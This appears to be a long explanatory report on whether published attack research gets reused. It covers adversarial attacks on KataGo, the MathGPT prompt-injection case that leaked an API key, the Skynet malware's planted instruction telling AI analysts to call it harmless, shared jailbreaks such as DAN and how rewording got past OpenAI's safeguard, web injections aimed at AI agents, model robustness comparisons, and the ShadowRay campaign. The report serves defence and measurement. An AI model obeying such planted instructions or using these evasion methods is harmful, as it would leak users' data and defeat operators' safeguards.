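The nine rounds gave partial protection. The final program usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. Two new attackers, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The attacker that still won 42% at 65,536 visits had trained through every round, which an outsider could not have done. But an outsider with more computing power might have got further. Tseng and colleagues point out that the original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so a flat training curve doesn't prove that a program is safe.

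Teaching KataGo to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days over the experiment's nine rounds, while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender can train only against attacks that somebody has already found, so a defender who wants to get ahead of attackers has to spend compute on the search as well.

The vision transformer was a test of what causes the weakness. Wu had suggested in the comments on the LessWrong post that the type of network KataGo uses was partly responsible. In a convolutional network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network could learn to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the group's stones. In a ring, the totals could go round and be counted again, so the group would look safer than it is. Large rings that matter probably occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so training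 would have done little to correct the error. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea, but did not know whether a transformer would do better.

Switching to a vision transformer did not remove the weakness. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it, and 78% at 65,536 visits after further training. The 467% in the table overstates the difficulty, because the transformer had little training and the attacker's extra training took less than that. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the study, suggests that the cause may lie in the game itself or in learning by self-play, which would explain why programs from different developers share the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may rarely meet a situation that neither side has a reason to create.

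Pelrine also tried to copy the new attacks by hand. The large ring worked on the third attempt, against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits. An earlier variant took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The ring against the vision transformer was the easiest. The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, worked for Pelrine only when KataGo did almost no search, and repeated attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website, explains that the attack needs more precision as search increases. So even a strong player with the full game records can't always learn to use a published weakness.

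### Where the comparison with deployed systems stops

Go players attack under unusually good conditions. They can practise on an exact copy of the program for as long as they like, they see at once whether an attack has worked, and they lose only time when one fails, with no risk of being blocked for trying repeatedly. A criminal facing a bank's fraud checks or a spam filter may have none of these advantages. Pelrine's attempts against the retrained KataGo give some idea of how much practice a human attacker may need even under these conditions.

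The players also differ from criminals in skill and motive, since they had years of experience at Go and were playing for interest. Their success shows that a person can learn a model's weakness from published records, but we can infer little from it about how many people would do so for money. Attacking other systems may take far less skill, since someone who copies a jailbreak may not need to learn anything.

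The defender's position differs too. KataGo has to answer each move and has no other protection, while a company can put filters around its model, limit the number of attempts, refuse doubtful requests or have staff review them. Tseng and colleagues did not test defences that adapt during an attack, which they list among ideas for future work. Their results apply to a fixed model with no other safeguards.

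Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI and worked on both studies, argues in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that if researchers cannot solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect of solving chatbot jailbreaks soon. Go does look like an easy place to build a dependable system, since the rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the program is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Gleave's argument is convincing for the chatbot model itself, which developers also commonly defend by training it against known examples. It is less convincing for a whole service, because a developer can reduce the harm from jailbreaks without making the model immune to them.

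## Attack prompts copied from public sources

Published attack prompts should be the easiest research for an attacker to use, because anyone can copy one and paste it into a chatbot, whereas a Go player has to practise a published attack before it works. In January 2023, a tester who had read about prompt injection used it to get a maths website's access key. Skynet, a malware prototype that Check Point reported in 2025, used equally familiar wording but failed. Studies of jailbreaks shared online in 2023, and of injections found on the web since, help explain why one attack worked and the other didn't.

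### MathGPT: a key within the model's reach

MathGPT was a public website that answered maths questions using GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Models at the time were poor at exact calculation but did better when they wrote a program to do it. So MathGPT had GPT-3 turn each question into a short program, ran the program on its own server, and displayed both the program and the answer.

According to MITRE, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp carried out the exercise on January 28, 2023. Stumpp knew that models like GPT-3 could be vulnerable to prompt injection and began by studying typical attack prompts. MITRE's case study cites a December 5, 2022 post on prompt injection by the security firm NCC Group, but MITRE doesn't specify which sources Stumpp read.

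Stumpp still had to find out how MathGPT worked. After entering questions and reading the programs it returned, Stumpp suspected that the site ran whatever code GPT-3 wrote, and confirmed this with a harmless test. Stumpp then got the site to display its server's settings, including its key for GPT-3. Another prompt started a calculation that never ended, and the site stopped responding until its server restarted.

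With the key, an attacker could have used GPT-3 at the owner's expense until the budget ran out. Stumpp instead reported the problem to the MathGPT team and to Streamlit, the platform that hosted the site. The teams replaced the key and began to filter certain prompts.

Replacing the key made the exposed one useless. The filter is a weaker fix, because GPT-3 might still follow an instruction that the filter doesn't recognise, and the site would then run the resulting program. A safer design would run each program in an isolated environment that holds no keys and stop it after a few seconds, but MITRE doesn't mention such a change.

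The published prompts gave Stumpp a starting point, but the site's design caused most of the damage. If MathGPT had displayed the programs instead of running them, the same prompts would only have put unwanted code on Stumpp's own screen.

### Skynet: familiar wording that failed

The Skynet malware targeted a recent practice among security analysts. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes how analysts connect language models to the tools they use to take suspicious programs apart. Some let the model run commands on the analyst's computer. A model that obeyed text planted in a malware sample might declare the sample harmless, and one that could run commands might do damage.

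A user in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded Skynet to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point's researchers made sure their models could do no harm, then had them examine the code. Both OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 carried on with the analysis.

The researchers attribute the failure to how the prompt was written. They think its author had much to learn about prompts and that the attempt was probably far from working, for many reasons. They did not test those reasons, so any fuller explanation is inference.

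Skynet's prompt may have failed because its wording was too well known. Developers commonly train models against published attacks, as KataGo's creator did, and Skynet's opening phrase was among the best known. The way the text reached the model may also have mattered. GPT-3 received Stumpp's prompts as requests from MathGPT's user, while Skynet's text was inside a program that the analyst had asked the model to examine, and a passage addressed to an AI is itself a reason to distrust a program. Or newer models may be better at keeping to the task they were given. Telling these explanations apart would require giving the same text to an older model, and to the newer models as a user's request. Check Point's test covers one sample and two models, so it can't show which explanation is right or how other analysis tools would have fared.

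The author may not have expected the prompt to work. Check Point speculates that the motive may have been practical interest, curiosity, a personal statement or all of these. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the author stored the prompt under an obscene name about AI, which would fit either a joke or an attack. The program collected private files from the computer it ran on but only printed them on the screen. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told The Stack that the program was far below the level of a state's hackers.

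Check Point expects better attempts. When analysts began running suspicious files in sandboxes (isolated test environments), malware authors developed hundreds of ways to detect or escape them, and the company thinks they will respond to AI analysts in the same way. Check Point research manager Eli Smadja calls Skynet "naive" but makes a similar prediction in an article held by the AI Incident Database. But Check Point also describes malware authors as conservative, reusing old code that works. If so, few are likely to copy an injection that failed, but one that worked reliably might circulate for years.

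### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

MathGPT and Skynet are single cases. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest early measurement of how copied prompts perform. It covers jailbreaks, which people began to trade soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, using 14 sources that included Reddit, Discord and websites that collect prompts. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

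The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of prompts with similar wording, which they called "communities". About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. The oldest and most widespread of them began with a prompt called DAN, short for "do anything now", which gave the study its title. It first appeared in the collection on January 8, 2023, and the researchers found no new versions after October. They suspect that OpenAI's updates had made it useless.

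Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted at least one, 632 posted only one, and commenters often discussed whether the prompt worked. But 28 accounts kept improving and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out.

To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers combined five from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules told the model not to answer. They tried each combination five times and counted a success when the model answered instead of refusing or evading the question. This came to 107,250 tests for each of six models.

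GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered an average of 69% of the questions with a jailbreak attached, compared with 41% without one. Many of the questions were about subjects such as political lobbying or financial advice, where the model rarely refused. Jailbreaks made the biggest difference on subjects where it usually refused. On illegal activity, it answered 5% of the questions without a jailbreak, an average of 52% with one, and all of them with the most effective jailbreak.

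Most of the prompts were written for ChatGPT, but they also worked on other models. The best prompt for each of the other five models got answers to at least 91% of the questions, and five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average copied prompt helped much less on some models. On Google's PaLM 2, it raised the share of answered questions only from 53% to 56%. Dolly, an open model with little safety training, answered 86% without a jailbreak, so an attacker using it had little need for a copied prompt.

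### How long the shared prompts worked

The earliest of the five strongest prompts had been online for more than 240 days when the researchers wrote, but it may not have worked for that whole time. A test by Shen and colleagues gives a better measure of how long the prompts worked. They ran the 55 prompts from the large families and another 129 from the small ones on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The figures are the share of forbidden questions that the model answered.

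| GPT-3.5 version, 2023 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The June update made almost no difference. In November most of the prompts stopped working, and about 71% of those from the large families succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The November version answered 42% of the questions when asked plainly but, on average, only 10% with a jailbreak attached.

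The researchers also attached some of the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and the model refused those too, so it was reacting to the jailbreak rather than the question. They infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised such prompts. The result for plain questions had not changed, which fits this inference, because a generally stricter model would have refused more of them.

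Prompts from the small families held up slightly better. Three still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November, two from Discord and one from a prompt-collecting website. Three prompts are too few to prove anything, but obscurity would explain the difference, since a provider can block a prompt only if it has seen that prompt or a similar one. Users of one family had asked others not to post its prompts publicly for fear of detection, and the family took 109 days to get from Discord to the prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

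Publishing a jailbreak therefore gave many more people access to the prompt and probably helped the provider block it. For most of 2023 the first effect was stronger, since publicly available prompts worked on both the March and June versions.

The November safeguard was easier to get around than the table suggests. When the researchers used software to reword the prompts, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, usually within ten attempts. So the update mainly stopped people who pasted old prompts unchanged. Separate filters added little protection. OpenAI's own content filter cut the average success rate on the March version by nine percentage points, and two filters from other suppliers cut it by three and two points.

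All six models are long out of date, so the 2023 success rates are not a reliable guide to current models. The way the prompts' effectiveness changed over time is more likely to still hold, because providers still update their models and people still share prompts.

### Injections on the open web

Someone using a jailbreak wants something from the model, whereas someone who puts an injection on a web page is waiting for another person's AI to read it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Data from two services that catalogue internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

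Most were not the work of criminals. Site operators had placed 78% of them on their own sites, and about 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display to visitors. The researchers sorted them by apparent purpose, and some have more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
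| Getting an AI visitor to reveal itself | 3,096 |
| Replacing the AI's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, a source or a person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs collect their content. The promotional injections are closer to fraud. They include 502 requests for favourable reviews and 48 recommendations of job applicants to software that screens applications.

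The 15,387 injections reduce to 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the total. This repetition is some evidence of copying, but the search method and repetition within sites both weaken it. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases drawn from published research, industry reports and known attacks, with common variations, and then checked the matches by hand. A search for known phrases finds injections that resemble published ones and misses original ones. Of the ten most common templates, four appeared on a single host each and a fifth on only two, so much of the repetition comes from individual operators putting the same text on hundreds of pages. Two templates did spread widely, one to 373 hosts and the other to 1,018, but their source is unknown.

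The copied text seldom works. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections, with each page in four formats. Smaller models followed the injection in up to 8% of trials when the page was plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format kept the page's structure, so that the model could tell a heading from a comment or a hidden field. This supports the idea that Skynet's instruction failed partly because of where it was, although Skynet's text was in a program rather than a web page.

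Google searched the same archive for similar phrases, sorted the results with its Gemini model, and then had people check them. It published the findings on April 23, 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Google found pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search results, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or make an agent delete its user's files. Google's staff thought most of the malicious attempts were experiments or pranks by individual site owners and unlikely to succeed.

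Google also looked at whether attackers were using published research, such as prompts security researchers released in 2025 that got AI systems to send out private data. It did not find significant numbers of attacks of that kind, and concluded that attackers had not yet used the research at scale. This is one of the clearer cases of research that criminals could have copied but mostly did not, at least on the public web.

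The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a web search doesn't cover email. In 2025, Radware demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that arrived by email. An attacker who wants one company's data would have little reason to leave the injection on a public page for a year, where Google and everyone else could find it.

Google's count of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published the percentage but not the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

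### What decides whether a copied prompt still works

An update can suddenly make a prompt useless, but only on the updated model. The old jailbreaks kept working on the March version of GPT-3.5 after OpenAI released a version that blocked most of them. A company that stays on an old version, perhaps because its product depends on predictable answers, also keeps that version's weaknesses. The problem is greater with models that people download and run themselves, since the developer can't replace those copies.

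Updates do not permanently solve the problem either. Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from. Defenders can still test each new version against a collection of public prompts before switching to it, and Shen and colleagues released their prompts partly for this purpose. Passing shows only that a model resists those prompts as published, and the rewording experiment suggests this may offer little protection against attackers who adapt them.

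An application's design affects what a copied prompt can do. It determines how the attacker's text reaches the model, whether as a user's request, a document to summarise or one field on a page whose structure is visible. It also determines what happens to the model's output, which the application may show to a person, check or, like MathGPT, run immediately. The company that builds the application controls both, even if it has no say in how the model was trained.

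What an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose 10,000 AI agents read a page containing an injection that works on 1% of them, so about 100 follow it. If those agents only write summaries, 100 people get a bad summary. If they can read their users' mail and send messages, the page's owner might get private data from 100 people without doing anything after posting the text. The estimate is rough because agents built on the same model tend to respond alike, so the real number could be close to zero or in the thousands. But a success rate that seems negligible for a summariser can be too high for an agent that handles money or passwords.

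An operator can reduce this risk by keeping access keys away from the model, requiring a person's approval before the model sends or deletes anything, and giving an agent that reads outside material no access to private data. These measures do not depend on recognising the attack, so they work against new wording too.

Permissions may also explain why so few criminals have copied the data-theft prompts. Google argues that such attacks used to be difficult, and that AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions reliably even after a successful injection. It expects the number and quality of attacks to rise because AI agents are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers can use their own agents to carry out attacks more cheaply.

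## Published robustness comparisons of models and providers

Jailbreaks that people shared in 2023 worked much better on some models than on others. A robustness comparison measures such differences by running the same test on models from several developers.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, the US government published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American models. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the US standards agency NIST, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Thirteen measured performance, and others measured how the models responded to attacks.

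One test in CAISI's 2025 comparison measured agent hijacking, its name for prompt injection against an agent working on a user's task. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was on average 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The other test used a common jailbreaking technique to make openly malicious requests. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models.

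The "12 times" figure is hard to use without the rates behind it, because it could mean 6% compared with 0.5%, or 48% compared with 4%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives one pair of rates. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. CAISI carried it out under a presidential plan that directs CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to check the method, but small choices in the test could not explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

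A bigger uncertainty is what CAISI compared. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models locally, but that can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, which their developers offer only as hosted services. If those services included filters, part of the gap may reflect the filters rather than the models. The comparison would still be fair for a company choosing between a US service and its own copy of DeepSeek, but it may not describe DeepSeek's own app.

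### Later comparisons

CAISI explained its method more fully in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The testers took 31 hijacking attacks from online sources and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents. They selected the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, to imitate an attacker who practises first. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

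The testers then used an automated system to search for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This part covered only one attack goal and one way of delivering the attack, so it is weaker evidence.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks to build working exploits for known browser flaws, where the request did not sound malicious. A single "safety score" would have hidden that difference.

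CAISI tested the US models with the filters used in their public versions. It tested the open-weight models without added filters, as a company running its own copy would have them. CAISI (2026) also warns in a summary that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreak prompts. A defender can therefore learn little from a low jailbreak score about what a determined criminal could do with such a model.

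The July 2026 government assessment *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* mainly measured how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks. It reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them, but it does not compare how easily models can be hijacked.

Developers also publish results about their rivals. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so an outside replication would be more useful than the exact range.

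### Attack success rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model. Anthropic's cards include attack success rates, the share of attacks that work. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much this rate depends on the conditions. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, compared with 57.1% with safeguards.

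Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the model's card, which gives an attack success rate of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate test of browser agents, the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

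So a model has no single attack success rate, and a reader has to look for the conditions behind each figure. The rate depends on the choice of attacks, since old public ones may give a lower rate than new ones, and the rate for the most successful of 31 attacks will be higher than the average for all 31. It also depends on the product, as the coding and computer-use results show, and on the safeguards, because a company that connects to a model in its own way may not get the filters the developer tested.

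An attack success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. If 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones and every attack failed, up to about 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Real attackers look for the scenarios the testers missed rather than sampling at random.

Anthropic has since released newer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November 2026 card, again includes a section on prompt injection in agents.

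### What happens over repeated attempts

The number of attempts can matter more than any other condition. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt.

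Attempts are rarely independent, though, and the 1% may be an average over very different scenarios. If the attack always worked in one scenario in 100 and never in the other 99, the average success rate would be 1%, but the chance of at least one success would still be 1% after 100 attempts. If the attack had a 2% success rate in half the scenarios and never worked in the rest, that chance would be about 43%. Variation of this kind can only lower the chance below what the formula gives.

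The published figures show the effect. The table also includes figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table's last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Measured rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
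| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Every measured success rate is below the rate expected if attempts were independent, and the difference is largest after many attempts, presumably because attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios and the hard ones remain. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 63% after 100 attempts, the same as for the hypothetical model with a rate of 1% per attempt, although Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate was nearly five times as high. A buyer can't work out the rates after repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate alone.

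Outside a test, the result of one attempt can also affect later ones, which may help either the attacker or the provider. If an attacker learned from failures and raised the success rate from 1% for the first 50 attempts to 3% for the next 50, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%. A provider that notices the failures can block the account after ten of them, preventing the remaining 90 attempts.

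The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for an attacker who tries one injection on many victims and doesn't care which of them it works on. The multi-attempt figures matter most to an organisation that expects someone to target it repeatedly.

### Do the comparisons help an attacker choose a target?

Published comparisons could help attackers choose which model to use or which companies to target. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can read that R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests. Someone who wants to hijack agents can read that agents built on DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack, and could look for companies that use them. There are more of these companies to find, since downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

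But an attacker can find out which model is weaker with a few requests. If one model complies with 94% of requests and another with 8%, sending ten requests to each would almost always show which is weaker. Small differences, such as the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 within 15 attempts, would take thousands of attempts to confirm, but they are of little use to an attacker.

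Choosing a victim by its model is harder than choosing a tool, because a robustness comparison doesn't show which organisations use each model. A criminal would more likely start with an organisation that has money or data worth stealing.

CAISI worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies to analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who can beat a strong model therefore has a reasonable chance against a victim whose model is unknown, but an attack developed on the weakest model in a table may work nowhere else.

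Buyers have more to gain from published comparisons than attackers do. The contest also showed that more capable models were not consistently more robust, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Testing a model is more work for a buyer, who needs to know how it holds up against many attack methods, than for an attacker, who needs only one that works. Developers don't always publish robustness results, either. Z.ai published none of its own on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so without outside comparisons a buyer would have had only the company's account of how well the model writes code.

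There seems to be no documented case of an attacker choosing a target from a published robustness comparison. The nearest evidence is about hackers choosing a model to use as a tool. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on June 25 that, according to Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint Security, hackers in Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Z.ai had released the model nine days earlier. CAISI did not publish its assessment until July 17, so the hackers can't have learned this from CAISI. They may have read another test, but the simpler explanation is that they tried the model themselves.

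As with research papers, the lack of known cases isn't strong evidence that attackers ignore the tables. A rise in attacks on DeepSeek-based agents after September 30, 2025 would be hard to attribute to the tables, because so many more people were using the models that attacks would probably have risen anyway.

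## Ray: a documented weakness its makers did not call a flaw

Ray is a software library for running AI work. By design, anyone who could reach a Ray installation's job service over a network could run code on its machines. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, openly acknowledged this but did not consider it a flaw. Many security tools therefore didn't warn operators about it, and attackers used it in at least two campaigns.

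### A job service without a login

Large models need more computing power than one machine can provide. Ray divides the work among a cluster of machines. According to Anyscale, Ray's users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI. A user submits a job, which can be any program, and the cluster runs it. By default, Ray did not check who had submitted the job.

The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) noticed this on August 22, 2023, and reported it to Anyscale six days later. An outsider who reached the job service could read everything stored in the cluster and might also get credentials for the owner's cloud account. Operators could turn on a certificate check, but Ray still gave everyone who passed it the same permissions.

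The researcher Bryce Bearchell reported the same weakness at about the same time through a platform run by Protect AI. The platform closed the reports because Anyscale considered the behaviour intended. On November 16, Protect AI published other flaws in Ray, along with a module for Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks. The module used the open job service, although Protect AI did not describe the missing login as a vulnerability. Bishop Fox published its advisory on November 27, so attack code was probably public 11 days before anyone publicly described the weakness as a flaw. The CVE record, CVE-2023-48022, appeared on November 28 with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

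### Why Anyscale disagreed

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (November 30, 2023) covers five reported problems. Anyscale had fixed four of them but said the fifth, the missing login, was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug".

Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so its security boundary is outside the cluster and the operator has to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. The company also feared that operators would rely on a built-in login and neglect to secure their networks. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

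Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, based its case on how Ray is used in practice. Its 2024 report, *ShadowRay*, points out that Ray's own deployment guide and the ready-made set-ups that companies copy made Ray's dashboard reachable over every network the machine was connected to. AI developers are often not security specialists, and the industry experts Oligo consulted did not know about the job service.

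Anyscale was right that a cluster on a closed network is not exposed and that Ray's users need to run arbitrary code. But default settings matter most for people who haven't read the security documentation, and Ray's default gave them no protection if they misconfigured the network. The promised login took about two years to arrive. According to Oligo Security, Anyscale considered it complex to build and likely to break existing installations.

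### The ShadowRay campaign of 2023–24

Oligo Security disclosed the attacks on March 26, 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the "ShadowRay" Campaign*. The oldest attack the researchers found dates from September 5, 2023, 12 weeks before Bishop Fox's advisory. The attacker used a cluster's job service to open a remote connection to it. The first mining software they found, which uses a victim's processors to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker, dates from February 21, 2024. The victims included universities, medical companies and video analytics firms.

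In MITRE's ATLAS case study AML.CS0023, attackers first scan for Ray dashboards that anyone on the internet can reach. They then submit jobs, which gives them access to the victim's models and data and to any credentials stored in the cluster.

Oligo Security found credentials for databases, cloud accounts and other machines on the compromised clusters. It also found access tokens for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe, Slack and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With a Hugging Face token, an attacker could replace a company's models with malicious versions. The clearest evidence of theft is for password hashes, scrambled passwords that a thief may be able to unscramble, because the clusters' job histories still contained the commands that had copied them. For most of the other credentials, the evidence shows only that attackers could have taken them.

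The mining is better documented. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

Estimates of the scale differ widely. Oligo Security wrote of thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Two days after its report, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 exposed dashboards worldwide. Both could be roughly right, because a cluster with one dashboard can contain many machines, and some operators may have closed theirs after reading the news. Oligo Security estimated that the affected machines and computing power might be worth almost a billion dollars. It found that the most expensive type of machine cost $858,480 a year to rent, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,100 of them for a year. The estimate covers the value of the equipment, and the victims'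 losses were probably much smaller.

Anyscale responded in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022 new verification tooling available* that the clusters were misconfigured and that clusters it hosts for customers already required a login. It also released a free tool, *ray-open-ports-checker*, that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster. In the tool's warning text, Anyscale calls such a set-up "extremely unsafe" and advises the operator to shut the cluster down if the finding is confirmed. So Anyscale and the researchers agreed that exposed clusters were dangerous but disagreed about whether Ray or its operators should prevent the exposure.

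### What the security tools left out

Many companies use scanners that check the names and version numbers of their installed software against a database of known flaws. This works well for an ordinary flaw that a new version fixes, but it worked badly for Ray for several reasons.

The CVE Program marks a record as disputed when somebody contests it and takes no position on who is right. Oligo Security found that many scanners ignore disputed records. In March 2024 the weakness was also missing from OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software.

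GitHub's advisory database, which many developers rely on, listed the weakness from November 28, 2023, but as an unreviewed entry copied automatically from a US government database. GitHub's Dependabot service warns developers when their projects use a package with a known flaw, but it has not sent warnings about unreviewed entries since at least 2021, according to GitHub's *Advisory database now includes an unreviewed advisories section* (2021). GitHub reviewed the entry on September 30, 2025, according to OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023). Developers who relied on Dependabot would therefore have received no warning about the weakness for 22 months. The software company Red Hat opened its own entry, *Ray Job Submission Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), on August 7, 2025.

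The version numbers were misleading too. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, the two that Bishop Fox had examined. An operator running version 2.9 could have received a clean report, although the job service worked the same way. GitHub's reviewed entry covers every version up to 2.49.2, but no later ones.

Scanner makers had some reason to leave the weakness out. A scanner that reads only package lists can't detect whether outsiders can reach a cluster, so it would have to warn every Ray user, including those with closed networks, and it could not recommend a version that fixed the problem. Checking from outside the network is a better test. Censys, which maps machines connected to the internet, flagged exposed dashboards to its customers regardless of the Ray version. Anyscale's tool runs a similar check, though the company warns that a clean result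 doesn't prove that every route into the cluster is closed.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In *ShadowRay 2.0* (November 2025), Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo Security reported a second campaign against the same weakness. They attribute the campaign to different attackers, a group using the name IronErn440, and think it may have started in September 2024.

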